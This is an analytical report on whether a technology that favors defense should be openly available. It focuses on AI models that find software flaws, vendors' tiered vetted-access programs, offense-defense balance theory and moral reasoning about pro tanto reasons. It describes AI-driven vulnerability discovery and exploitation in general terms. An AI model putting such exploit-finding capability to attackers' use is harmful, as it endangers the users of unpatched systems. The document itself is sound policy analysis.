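# Does the defense-dominance of a technology justify unrestricted access to it?

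## What is the question, and who has answered it?

A fuzzer is a program that looks for flaws in other programs by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and recording which ones make them crash, because a crash often indicates a mistake in the code. Security researchers have long used fuzzers to test FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video that nearly every major video service relies on, by generating millions of video files. A maintainer of FFmpeg and an intruder can run the same fuzzer in the same way, but once it reveals a flaw, the maintainer can repair it, while the intruder can try to build an attack on every machine that still runs the unrepaired version.

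When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, some people feared that they would help attackers find flaws faster. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) grant that they did, but count fuzzers among the security tools that have helped defenders more than attackers. They point to OSS-Fuzz, a project that devotes large resources to securing important open-source code. This is a judgment by practitioners about the history of their field, and they don't count how many flaws were repaired and how many were exploited.

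If the judgment is right, fuzzers are defense-dominant, meaning that they prevent more harm than they enable when attackers and defenders both have them. This report asks whether defense-dominance is enough to justify unrestricted access, in which anyone may obtain and use a technology without vetting, monitoring or limits on purpose. The question applies to technology in general, but AI models that find software flaws have recently given it practical importance.

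The question arises only for dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Pattern-recognition software, for instance, can detect an intruder's unusual behavior on a network, and it can also help design an attack that escapes detection. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses this example to argue that whether an AI technology favors offense or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and is not intrinsic to the technology. If so, the access policy partly determines which side gains, and nobody can work out the balance from the technology alone before deciding who should have access.

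The offense-defense balance is how easy attack is relative to defense in a given domain. The idea comes from the study of war. Its classic statement is Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, where one state's efforts to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones, and that geography and technology influence both. How to measure the balance remains in dispute, and the blog essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1*, from The Course Correct, denies that there is a single balance to measure.

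Jervis asked when states can safely cooperate. Whether to publish a discovery or release a tool is a different question, and AI researchers who took it up drew much of their thinking from computer security, where people had argued for years over whether to publish the software flaws they found. Publishing a flaw alerts attackers, but it also lets the software's makers write a fix and its users install it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept that disclosing software flaws often favors defense. They object that the AI community had adopted this conclusion along with the concepts, although nothing guarantees that it holds for AI research. The balance varies between scientific fields, and a policy that works for flaws in a web browser may work poorly for problems that an update cannot fix.

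### The range of access policies

Several policies lie between keeping a technology secret and giving it to everyone, and they differ in what a developer can undo after a mistake. For AI models, the most open policy is open weights, which means the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. For other technologies, the equivalent is publishing the full design or method.

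| Policy | Who can use the technology | What the developer can reverse | What is beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The developer, without outsiders knowing that the technology exists | The secrecy itself, by disclosing later | The time that outside defenders spent without it |
| Use by the developer alone | The developer, who may pass results to others | Its own use, which it can stop or extend to others | Public knowledge that such a thing can be built |
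| Vetted users | People and organizations that pass a check, usually under monitoring | Any user's access, and the range of permitted uses | Whatever those users have already found or made |
| Monitored public service | Anyone who signs up, within limits that the developer enforces | Any account, the limits, or the whole service | The same, for a much larger and less familiar group of users |
| Open weights or full publication | Anyone, for any purpose | Only its plans for later versions | The technology itself |

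Only the last row describes unrestricted access. Anybody can join a monitored public service too, but the developer still sees what its users do and can refuse a request or close an account. People who say that a technology should be "available to everyone" may mean either policy. If the decision proves to be a mistake, a developer can correct it within a day for a public service but cannot undo a release of weights.

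A single technology can also belong in several rows at once. Carlini and his coauthors at Anthropic, an AI developer, describe using Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For some weeks they ran it on open-source code and reported the flaws it found to the maintainers, while outside partners were already trying it on their own systems. The researchers had to restrict access to the findings as well as the model. More than 99 percent of the flaws still lacked a fix, so for many reports they published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that will let them prove later what they had found without revealing it now.

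OpenAI has divided the middle of the range into more levels of access. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes broad access to the company's general models, with safeguards, alongside a program for people who verify their identity as defenders. Members get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Those in the highest tiers can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that OpenAI trained to be more permissive and that can, for example, help analyze a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the program, but first offered the permissive model to a smaller group. According to *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company still restricts some requests even in the version of that later model for verified defenders.

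A developer can move down the table at any time, but moving back up gets harder with each row and is impossible from the last. Waiting is also risky, because attackers may exploit a flaw that a wider group of defenders would have found and repaired, and a later release would not undo the damage.

### From balance to access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) contains the clearest published statement that defense-dominance is enough to justify unrestricted access to a technology, although the paper argues for tighter control over advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. The paper includes a small diagram on when a dual-use technology should spread without restrictions, and part of its caption reads, "Defense-dominant dual-use technology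 should be widely proliferated."

The diagram is a decision tree with two questions about a dual-use technology. The first is whether the technology favors offense or defense. If it is defense-dominant, the tree ends with the advice to proliferate it widely. If it is offense-dominant, the second question is whether it is catastrophic. The authors call proliferation debatable if the harm would stay local, and advise limiting it if the harm could scale.

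In the diagram, the question about catastrophe comes up only for offense-dominant technologies, so a technology that helps defenders on balance passes without any check on how bad its worst misuse could be. The wording also shifts between "widely", in the caption, and "without restrictions", in the diagram's title. These are different, because a program that gave access to every competent defender in the world after an identity check would spread a technology widely while still restricting it. The diagram comes with little commentary, and it may be unfair to treat a summary figure as a worked-out theory. But the rule it expresses is definite enough to examine: if a dual-use technology is defense-dominant, it should be available to all.

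Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not think the rule justifies unrestricted access to advanced AI. They argue that AI is often offense-dominant, and that attackers hold large advantages in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still working on a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. In power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, known flaws can stay open for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt service to install a fix, the software's maker has closed, or other equipment depends on the old version. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. They conclude that access to AI systems capable of engineering weapons of mass destruction must be restricted, and they propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match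 expert virologists.

They also make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. Such software suffers much less from late repairs and can hold up better. One AI model that finds flaws might then strengthen browsers and endanger water plants. This complicates their decision tree, which depends on the balance between offense and defense for "a technology". A developer who publishes a model's weights releases them for every use at once, and the tree has no step for combining the two results.

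In the same paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attribute the opposite conclusion about AI to a camp they call "hands-off", whose strategy they reject as neither credible nor coherent. By their account, this camp opposes government testing requirements and export controls on AI chips, and it wants American developers to keep releasing the weights of advanced models. The camp supposedly accepts that hostile states and rogue actors may use those models, but sees no real security threat because AI's capabilities are defense-dominant. This is an opponent's summary, and the paragraph names nobody who holds the view, so it does not establish how many advocates of open weights base their case on the balance between offense and defense.

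If the description is fair, though, both sides agree that access should depend on whether AI favors offense or defense, and they disagree about which it favors. The hands-off camp argues that AI favors defense, so models should be open. The paper argues that AI favors offense in the most dangerous areas, so models should not be open. In much of the writing on AI and security, the policy likewise seems to follow from whether attackers or defenders gain more.

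Specialists have not established whether AI favors cyber defense or offense. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that AI automation helps defense more, reasoning from attackers' need for creative deception. In a 2026 expert consultation, the US National Academies stress, as Hendrycks and his coauthors do, that defenders have to protect every asset all the time while attackers have to succeed only once. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, doubts that the question has a single answer, because attackers and defenders pursue too many different goals in too many ways. If CSET is right, the first branch of the decision tree has no answer for cyber-capable AI as a whole, and waiting for one would delay the choice of a policy indefinitely.

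In 2026, some developers took a position that fits neither side of this quarrel. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful language models, like fuzzers before them, to benefit defenders more than attackers once the security field reaches a new equilibrium. They published that forecast on the day Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would instead give it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. They explained the restriction by writing that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

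Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, and the maintainers have since fixed it. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. An attacker with the same model could have run the same search at the same cost, and would not have told the maintainers.

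OpenAI also restricted its most permissive cyber model that April, but for a different reason. It called cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It did not predict that defenders would eventually win, so Anthropic's combination of optimism about defense and restricted access does not represent the whole industry. Both companies also sell access to their models, which gives them a commercial reason to keep the weights private whatever they believe about the balance between offense and defense.

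Anthropic's policy can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the company accepts the rule in the decision tree but thinks its condition is not yet met. It expects the model to be defense-dominant later and holds that wide release can wait until then. Most of what Carlini and colleagues write about the transition supports this reading. But their plans for the period after the transition do not include unrestricted access either. They want users eventually to deploy models of this class at scale, which they say requires safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. A developer can enforce such safeguards on a service it runs but not on published weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

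By October 2026 Anthropic had moved some way toward that arrangement. An October 6 note at the top of its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, who get advanced cyber capabilities and less blocking than other users. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders" and plans to pursue it through a larger program of vetted access. On this second reading, Anthropic rejects the rule itself, because it expects defense to dominate but still intends to require a check for some uses.

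## What does it mean for a technology to favor defense?

Whether Anthropic's forecast that language models will benefit defenders more than attackers comes true could depend on the measure used. People who say that a technology favors defense may mean that attack costs more than defense, that fewer attacks succeed when both sides invest more, that total harm falls when everyone has the technology, or that publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Only the claim about total harm is defense-dominance in the strict sense. The other three are easier to estimate and can serve as evidence for it, but each can also lead to the opposite conclusion.

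### The cost of attack and the cost of defense

The traditional measure is a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 article about war, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defenses worth $1 million, the ratio is 3:1 and defense has the advantage. Many writers on cyber conflict apply a similar ratio to break-ins.

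Quoting the ratio as a fixed number assumes that it stays the same at any scale. A ratio of 3 to 1, for example, would mean that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million of defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio need not stay constant. They add that attacks can partly succeed, as when an intruder cuts the power to only some districts. They therefore measure how much an attacker must invest to expect a given degree of success against a given level of defense, and the result can change as the defender spends more.

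A cost ratio also leaves out what the attack is worth to the attacker. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measurement must count an operation's value to both sides as well as its cost. Her test case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief based on her article concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Defense therefore had the advantage on cost alone, but the attackers went ahead anyway. A government that cares enough about its target will pay several times what the defender pays, so predicting harm from the ratio also requires knowing how much attackers are willing to spend.

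The prices are uncertain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study from Georgetown's CSET, mentions estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million.

### What happens when both sides invest more

A tool that finds software flaws makes each hour of searching more productive. If attackers and defenders both get the tool, it is as if both had invested more in the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask which side gains when both invest more. They analyze two cases, ground invasions and the search for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. In their model of the search, an attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed.

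Suppose that a program contains N flaws. The attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D units, and each unit finds one flaw on average. Both search at random and independently of each other. The attacker then finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of them. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N.

For a program with ten flaws and two sides that make equal efforts, the formula gives these values:

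| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of these the defender missed | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender search for flaws at random and with little effort, they seldom find the same ones, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. As both put in more effort, the defender finds a growing share of the flaws the attacker finds, until the defender has found them all and the attacker has none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

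If a tool triples the productivity of both sides, whether it favors defense depends on how thoroughly people had already searched the program. If each side starts at one unit of effort, the attacker's zero-days rise from 0.9 to 2.1, but if each starts at three units, they fall from 2.1 to 0.9. Both sides have the same tool in both cases, so nobody could tell which side it favors by inspecting the tool alone.

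The same thing happens wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack. A wall along half a border protects very little, because an invader can walk around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. But some defenses never reach full coverage. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor succeeds 80 percent of the time, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with enough interceptors to close every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Although an interceptor is a purely defensive device, the attacker benefits when both fleets build more missiles, however many they already have.

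For simplicity, the flaw-finding model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add them with almost every update, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Automated tools may well lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender and might cancel the attacker's early gain. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, and their paper does not prove that attackers will gain first. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, in which case defensive searching achieves little. The model's results match his conclusion at low levels of effort but not at high ones. However, nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains,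 so it is unclear which row of the table applies to it.

In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. Real defenders face a patch gap, the time between the publication of a software fix and its installation, and attackers can use the flaw on any system that hasn't installed the fix. Even if no zero-days remained, attackers could still break in through known flaws.

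### Total harm when everyone has the technology

Counting harm directly avoids this problem, but it means including quantities that the other measures ignore. Suppose that companies in a country suffer 100 successful intrusions a year at an average loss of $1 million, and that after a new tool spreads they suffer 60 at an average loss of $2 million. Judged by the number of incidents, attacks have become harder, but the total loss has risen from $100 million to $120 million. The total should also include what the companies spend on running the tool, as well as any inconvenience. Lohn mentions the frustration of remembering thirty passwords and of working in facilities cut off from outside networks.

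A technology that makes attack harder can still increase total harm once military spending is counted. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attack is difficult and a small army is enough to deter it. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they need large armies to keep the peace and the wars that still occur are large. When offense has a very high advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less costly. In this model, a technology that moved two states from a very high offensive advantage to an intermediate one would make attack harder and leave both worse off. The model is about states and armies, so its results may not carry over to hackers.

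Whether a technology favors defense also depends on whose harm counts. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* treats society as a whole as the party at risk, on the grounds that releasing an advanced AI system affects everyone, not just two rivals. This scope seems right for a decision about public access, but it makes the balance very hard to measure. Doing so requires estimating the attacks that would have happened without the technology, and prevented attacks often leave no record.

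### The effect of publishing one item of knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe ask a narrower question, whether publishing a particular result, such as a software flaw, a method or a trained model, would on balance increase or reduce its misuse. Their answer depends on several factors.

Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge, could work it out themselves or could get it from one another. Researchers sometimes add that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it to justify publishing. They want researchers to consider which decision the whole field should adopt.

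The attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while using others takes money and skills that few people have. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge, since the design of a detection system shows them what to avoid. The people who gain most from a publication can apply its findings but could not have discovered them. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps highly skilled teams, program code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

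Both points apply to defenders as well. A warning about a hidden weakness may be valuable to them, but they already know about obvious misuses. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, and on whether a solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may lie in the system's basic design. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defense.

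Once a solution exists, it has to spread. The owner of a website can fix it for all visitors at once, but if the solution is a new lock or a new habit, millions of people have to act separately. The more damage a weakness could cause, the more good or harm publishing it can do, so publishing a weakness in Facebook has larger consequences than publishing one in a small website.

Disclosing software flaws favors defense on nearly every count. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws on their own, so keeping them secret protects users less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 discovery about physical locks, in which a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys,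 which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing nuclear research favors defense even less, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also made comparisons to that field. One of two students who rebuilt the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months.

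Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the comparison fails where nobody can write a patch. AI can imitate people, and its misuse often exploits ordinary social life. Criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone relied on people recognizing each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial solution. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring private calls, and would sometimes flag real voices. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles their own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with unrestricted access to the detector could filter articles in the same way.

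They add that the defenders will sometimes be large technology companies, which employ AI researchers and are the most likely to discover a result on their own. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis leaves out all the other benefits of open science, so even clear harm to security would not settle whether to publish.

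Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason applies less well to the cyber-capable models of 2026. These models find software flaws, which software makers can often repair, so some of the conditions that favor disclosing flaws also hold for the models. But the favorable case Shevlane and Dafoe describe is the publication of one flaw after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Releasing a model would give everyone a way to find many flaws that makers don't yet know about.

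Peter Swire, a law professor, had proposed a simpler model in 2004. He began with two seemingly contradictory slogans, "no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from the military. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

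| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The slogans belong to different cells of the table. Secrecy works best against a first attack, such as an assault on a base whose minefields the enemy has never seen. It works badly for a firewall or a mass-market program, which attackers can easily probe thousands of times, learning a little from each attempt. Swire also finds that disclosure does more good when many outsiders depend on the system, when defenders can't be informed without attackers learning the same thing, and when no one can order the defenders to install a defense. An army can usually inform its defenders privately and order them to act. These conditions depend more on how the defenders are organized than on what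 is disclosed, so the same information could belong in different cells for an army and for the users of a web browser.

The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised Swire's model but called it only semi-mathematical because it ranks factors as high or low without using numbers. In a reply to Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

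### Doubts about the concept

A technology may not have an offense-defense balance of its own if the result depends so much on who is defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The Course Correct illustrates this with imaginary countries. To seize half of a mountainous neighbor, an invader might have to spend three times as much as the defender. To seize all of it with the same weapons on both sides, the invader might only have to match the defender's spending, because a small population cannot guard the whole territory. Slayton adds that the balance also depends on how competent organizations are. According to the Belfer Center's brief, much of what looks like an offensive advantage in cyberspace comes from attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management. A bank and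 an understaffed hospital could buy the same security tool, and the defender might have the advantage at the bank while the attacker has it at the hospital.

This is a good objection to calling a technology defensive by nature. It is a weaker objection to a claim about the technology's total effect in the world as it is, since a technology can shift many separate balances in the same direction. But as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* notes, one AI system can favor offense in one area and defense in another, and anyone adding up the effects then has to decide how much weight to give each.

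Attack and defense can also be hard to separate. A criminal group has to protect its own servers, and an invading army has to hold the ground it takes. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* notes that offensive and defensive cyber operations require similar skills. The Course Correct argues that when either of two rivals might strike first, one has to combine the balance between the first country's attack and the second's defense with the balance in the other direction. Suppose an attack by country X costs three times as much as country Y's defense, while an attack by Y costs a sixth as much as X's defense. The ratios of attack cost to defense cost are 3:1 and 1:6. Their product is 1:2, which favors offense, and both countries have a reason to attack even though Y is well defended.

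Building better defenses for X could correct this and still make the world more dangerous. In the essay's example, a third country has biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. Sealing X's borders with walls would remove that fear.

The Course Correct acknowledges that attacker and defender have fixed roles in some conflicts, such as one with a lone bioterrorist. The same is true when a gang holds a hospital's records for ransom, because the hospital doesn't attack the gang. Much of the misuse that people fear from open access has this form, so blurred roles are a bigger problem for theories of rivalry between states than for decisions about who may use a tool.

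History is another reason to doubt that a given technology strongly favors one side. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen by about seven orders of magnitude, yet neither hackers nor defenders have gained a decisive advantage. War deaths per capita varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though weapons changed from swords to airstrikes. If even revolutions in technology leave the balance roughly where it was, anyone who calls a new technology strongly defense-dominant or offense-dominant needs good evidence.

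War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense because they also depend on what governments decide to do. When conquest becomes harder, rulers may attack less often or raise larger armies. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the machine gun and barbed wire as a common example of a large shift toward defense, one that European governments failed to anticipate before the First World War. The balance between states can also stay stable while the number of people one armed individual can kill changes greatly.

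Lohn's study is the most extensive attempt to measure the offense-defense balance for AI and cyber conflict. He collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defense does, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how advances in AI might affect each. For example, defenders design and observe their own networks and outnumber attackers, while attackers choose the target and the moment. He identified 44 expected effects, which he calls preliminary and uncertain. Because "balance" can refer to stability, expense, damage, coercion or inconvenience, he concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. He recommends asking which way AI shifts the balance and how to push it toward defense.

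According to CSET's summary of this work, for the shift to favor defenders, AI would have to reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them. Defenders would also have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and exploit their ability to slow intruders down. System designers could undermine this advantage, for instance by removing manual controls that people need during an attack.

The Course Correct is more pessimistic about adding balances together. It tries averaging them across conflicts and warns that a good average may hide one conflict that destroys the country. It calls what defense-dominance means for a whole system "hugely underexplored", but still supports the careful development of defensive technology.

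Replies to this kind of skepticism predate the debate about AI. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed their cost ratio because critics had complained that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet shows that a researcher can estimate costs and values for one operation against one target. Both replies succeed by keeping the question narrow, as the skeptics ask, and neither produces a figure for a general-purpose AI model.

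Lohn's question about shifts is more useful for deciding access, because a particular tool may reduce the harm attackers do even if cyberspace favors them overall.

### What a careful claim must specify

The claim "AI that finds software flaws favors defense" is too vague to test. A more precise version might be that if the makers of automatically updating web browsers and the criminals who attack those browsers all have unrestricted access to a particular model, browser users will lose less to break-ins over the next five years than they would have without it.

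Whether a technology favors defense depends on who is at risk, which attack they face, and the period considered. A technology that helps developers repair software may not favor defense for the customers of a water company that rarely updates its systems. A repaired browser also doesn't protect anyone from a caller with a cloned voice. Attackers may gain in the first months and lose over five years, as happens in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when both sides' efforts start low and keep growing.

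Defense-dominance describes a world in which both sides have the technology, and this level of access is the easiest part to forget. In the example with ten flaws, a tool that triples both sides' effort from three units to nine lowers the attacker's zero-days from 2.1 to 0.9, so it favors defense. If every defender had the tool and no attacker did, the attacker would have 0.3 zero-days.

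## Why is a favorable balance a reason for open access but not yet a verdict?

As in the example of the program with ten flaws, a tool can favor defense when both sides have it and still protect better when only the defender has it. The favorable balance is a reason for open access, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the tool. Moral philosophers have long studied how a consideration can carry real weight without settling what to do, usually starting with cases much simpler than access to software.

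### A promise and an accident

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) holds that you would be justified in breaking the promise, but that the promise would still count. You would rightly feel some compunction, though not shame, and you would owe it to your friend to make up for your absence somehow. Ross called keeping the promise a prima facie duty, meaning that it would be your actual duty if the act had no other morally significant feature. Your actual duty depends on the whole nature of the act, including what happens to the victims if you walk past.

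Ross apologized for the phrase "prima facie", Latin for "at first sight", because it suggests an appearance that may turn out to be illusory. Shelly Kagan proposed "pro tanto" as a better term in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). In a passage quoted in Sophia's online course *Prima Facie Ethics*, he explains that a prima facie reason appears to be a reason but may not be one. A pro tanto reason has "genuine weight", although other considerations may outweigh it. Kagan thinks Ross meant pro tanto reasons all along. So a critic who calls a technology's favorable balance "only a pro tanto reason" for open access may fully accept that the balance is favorable.

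An all-things-considered verdict is a judgment about what to do after weighing every relevant reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, such a judgment can be about what someone ought to, must or may do. In access policy, a verdict that a developer may publish a model means only that publishing it isn't wrong, whereas a verdict that the developer must publish it means that withholding it is wrong.

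In *Reasons*, John Broome (2004) distinguishes pro tanto reasons from "perfect" ones. A perfect reason is a fact that explains why you ought to do something, while a pro tanto reason is only part of such an explanation. Broome compares the weighing of pro tanto reasons to a mechanical scale, a model that *Weighing Explanations* (2015) examines. You can't explain why one pan of a scale went down without mentioning what was in the other. Nebel (2019) gives the example of hunger, which may be a reason to steal someone's food even though you ought not to steal it.

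The decision tree in *Superintelligence Strategy* treats defense-dominance as a perfect reason, because nothing goes into the other pan.

### Outweighed, undercut or disabled

In Ross's example, the need to help at an accident outweighs a promise to a friend, but whoever breaks the promise still owes the friend something. Similarly, suppose a tool for inspecting medical devices would prevent hundreds of thefts of patient records but would also show a few attackers how to stop pacemakers. A regulator might be right to restrict the tool, yet the hospitals would lose something valuable. If Ross's view carries over, the regulator would owe the hospitals something in return, such as free inspections by people who have permission to use the tool.

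Ross also denies that the act producing the most good is always right. He imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. He thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise. Similarly, if a developer has promised software maintainers to keep flaws in their software private until they have a fix, that promise counts against publishing early, even if doing so might prevent slightly more harm than waiting.

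Utilitarians, who judge acts by the good they produce, can reply that broken promises erode trust and that this damage belongs in the total, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. Ross answers that even with the lost trust included, the total will sometimes slightly favor breaking the promise. Whoever is right, a developer who counts only the attacks prevented and enabled has left something out.

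A reason can also fail because you learn that the evidence for it is unreliable. The philosopher John Pollock called such information an undercutting defeater. For example, if an object looks red and you then learn that a red light is shining on it, you no longer have good evidence that the object is red, but you haven't learned that it is some other color.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favor defense as fuzzers did, and they point to OSS-Fuzz. But if fuzzers helped defenders mainly because OSS-Fuzz devoted so many resources to running them on important code, their history would be weak evidence about a model released without a similar project. The model might still favor defense, but its advocates would need other reasons to think so.

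Jonathan Dancy describes a different kind of failure. You normally have a reason to do what you promised, but a promise extracted by threats may give you no reason at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls the coercion a disabler, a circumstance that prevents a fact from being the reason it would otherwise be. Such a promise has no weight, so you can break it without owing anyone an apology.

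A favorable balance usually stops being a reason for open access when defenders cannot or will not use the tool. A vulnerability scanner may favor defense wherever operators run it and repair the flaws it finds. But a small water company may have nobody to run it, or may be unable to fix a controller because the manufacturer has closed. A hospital might refuse to scan its network because its lawyers fear a written record of flaws it can't afford to repair. Attackers who run the same scanner on these systems have none of these difficulties, so its good results elsewhere are no reason to release it for the sake of the water company or the hospital.

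Philosophers of knowledge often use "undercutting defeater" for what Dancy would call a disabler, but it helps to separate the two here because they call for different remedies. If the evidence that a scanner favors defense is poor, the remedy is to collect better evidence. If the evidence is good but the water company can't act on what the scanner finds, more research on the scanner won't help, but money for engineers and new controllers might.

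Some philosophers would object that the example states the reason carelessly. They would say the full reason for release is that the scanner favors defense and the defenders will use it, which is false for the water company. Garrett Cullity argues against this view in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). He holds that what belongs in a reason depends on what people can normally take for granted. For example, your reason for going to the pub is that you would enjoy it. You don't have to add that the enjoyment is harmless, even though you would have no such reason if the enjoyment were cruel.

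Whichever side is right, a policymaker has to check whether defenders will use the scanner. But Cullity's point may explain why people forget to check. Browser makers can assume that users will receive a fix, because updates install themselves, so for browsers "this tool favors defense" is a complete enough reason for open access. Someone who gives the same reason for water systems makes the same assumption, but it doesn't hold there.

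### The argument and its missing premises

The inference from defense-dominance to unrestricted access can be written in four steps:

1. This technology favors defense: it prevents more harm than it enables when attackers and defenders both have it.
2. If access is unrestricted, attackers and defenders will both have it.
3. Therefore, unrestricted access will prevent more harm than it enables.
4. Therefore, access should be unrestricted.

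The third step follows from the first two, but the second is less obvious than it looks. Unrestricted access lets anyone obtain the technology, but it doesn't ensure that the people who need it will have it in working order, as the water company's case shows.

The larger gap comes between the prediction that open access will prevent more harm than it enables and the conclusion that access should be unrestricted. Closing it takes at least four more premises:

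- No better policy is available.
- Defenders gain soon enough.
- Open access leaves no severe or unfair harm that would outweigh the benefit.
- The assessment of the balance is right, or reliable enough to act on.

The need to compare policies doesn't depend on any particular moral theory. Under a standard principle in the literature on weighing reasons, an option is permissible only if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative. Ross compares all the acts open to a person and picks the one with the greatest balance of rightness over wrongness. His opponent G. E. Moore held that an act is right if it produces more good than any other act open to the agent. Neither would accept that a policy is right merely because it does more good than harm.

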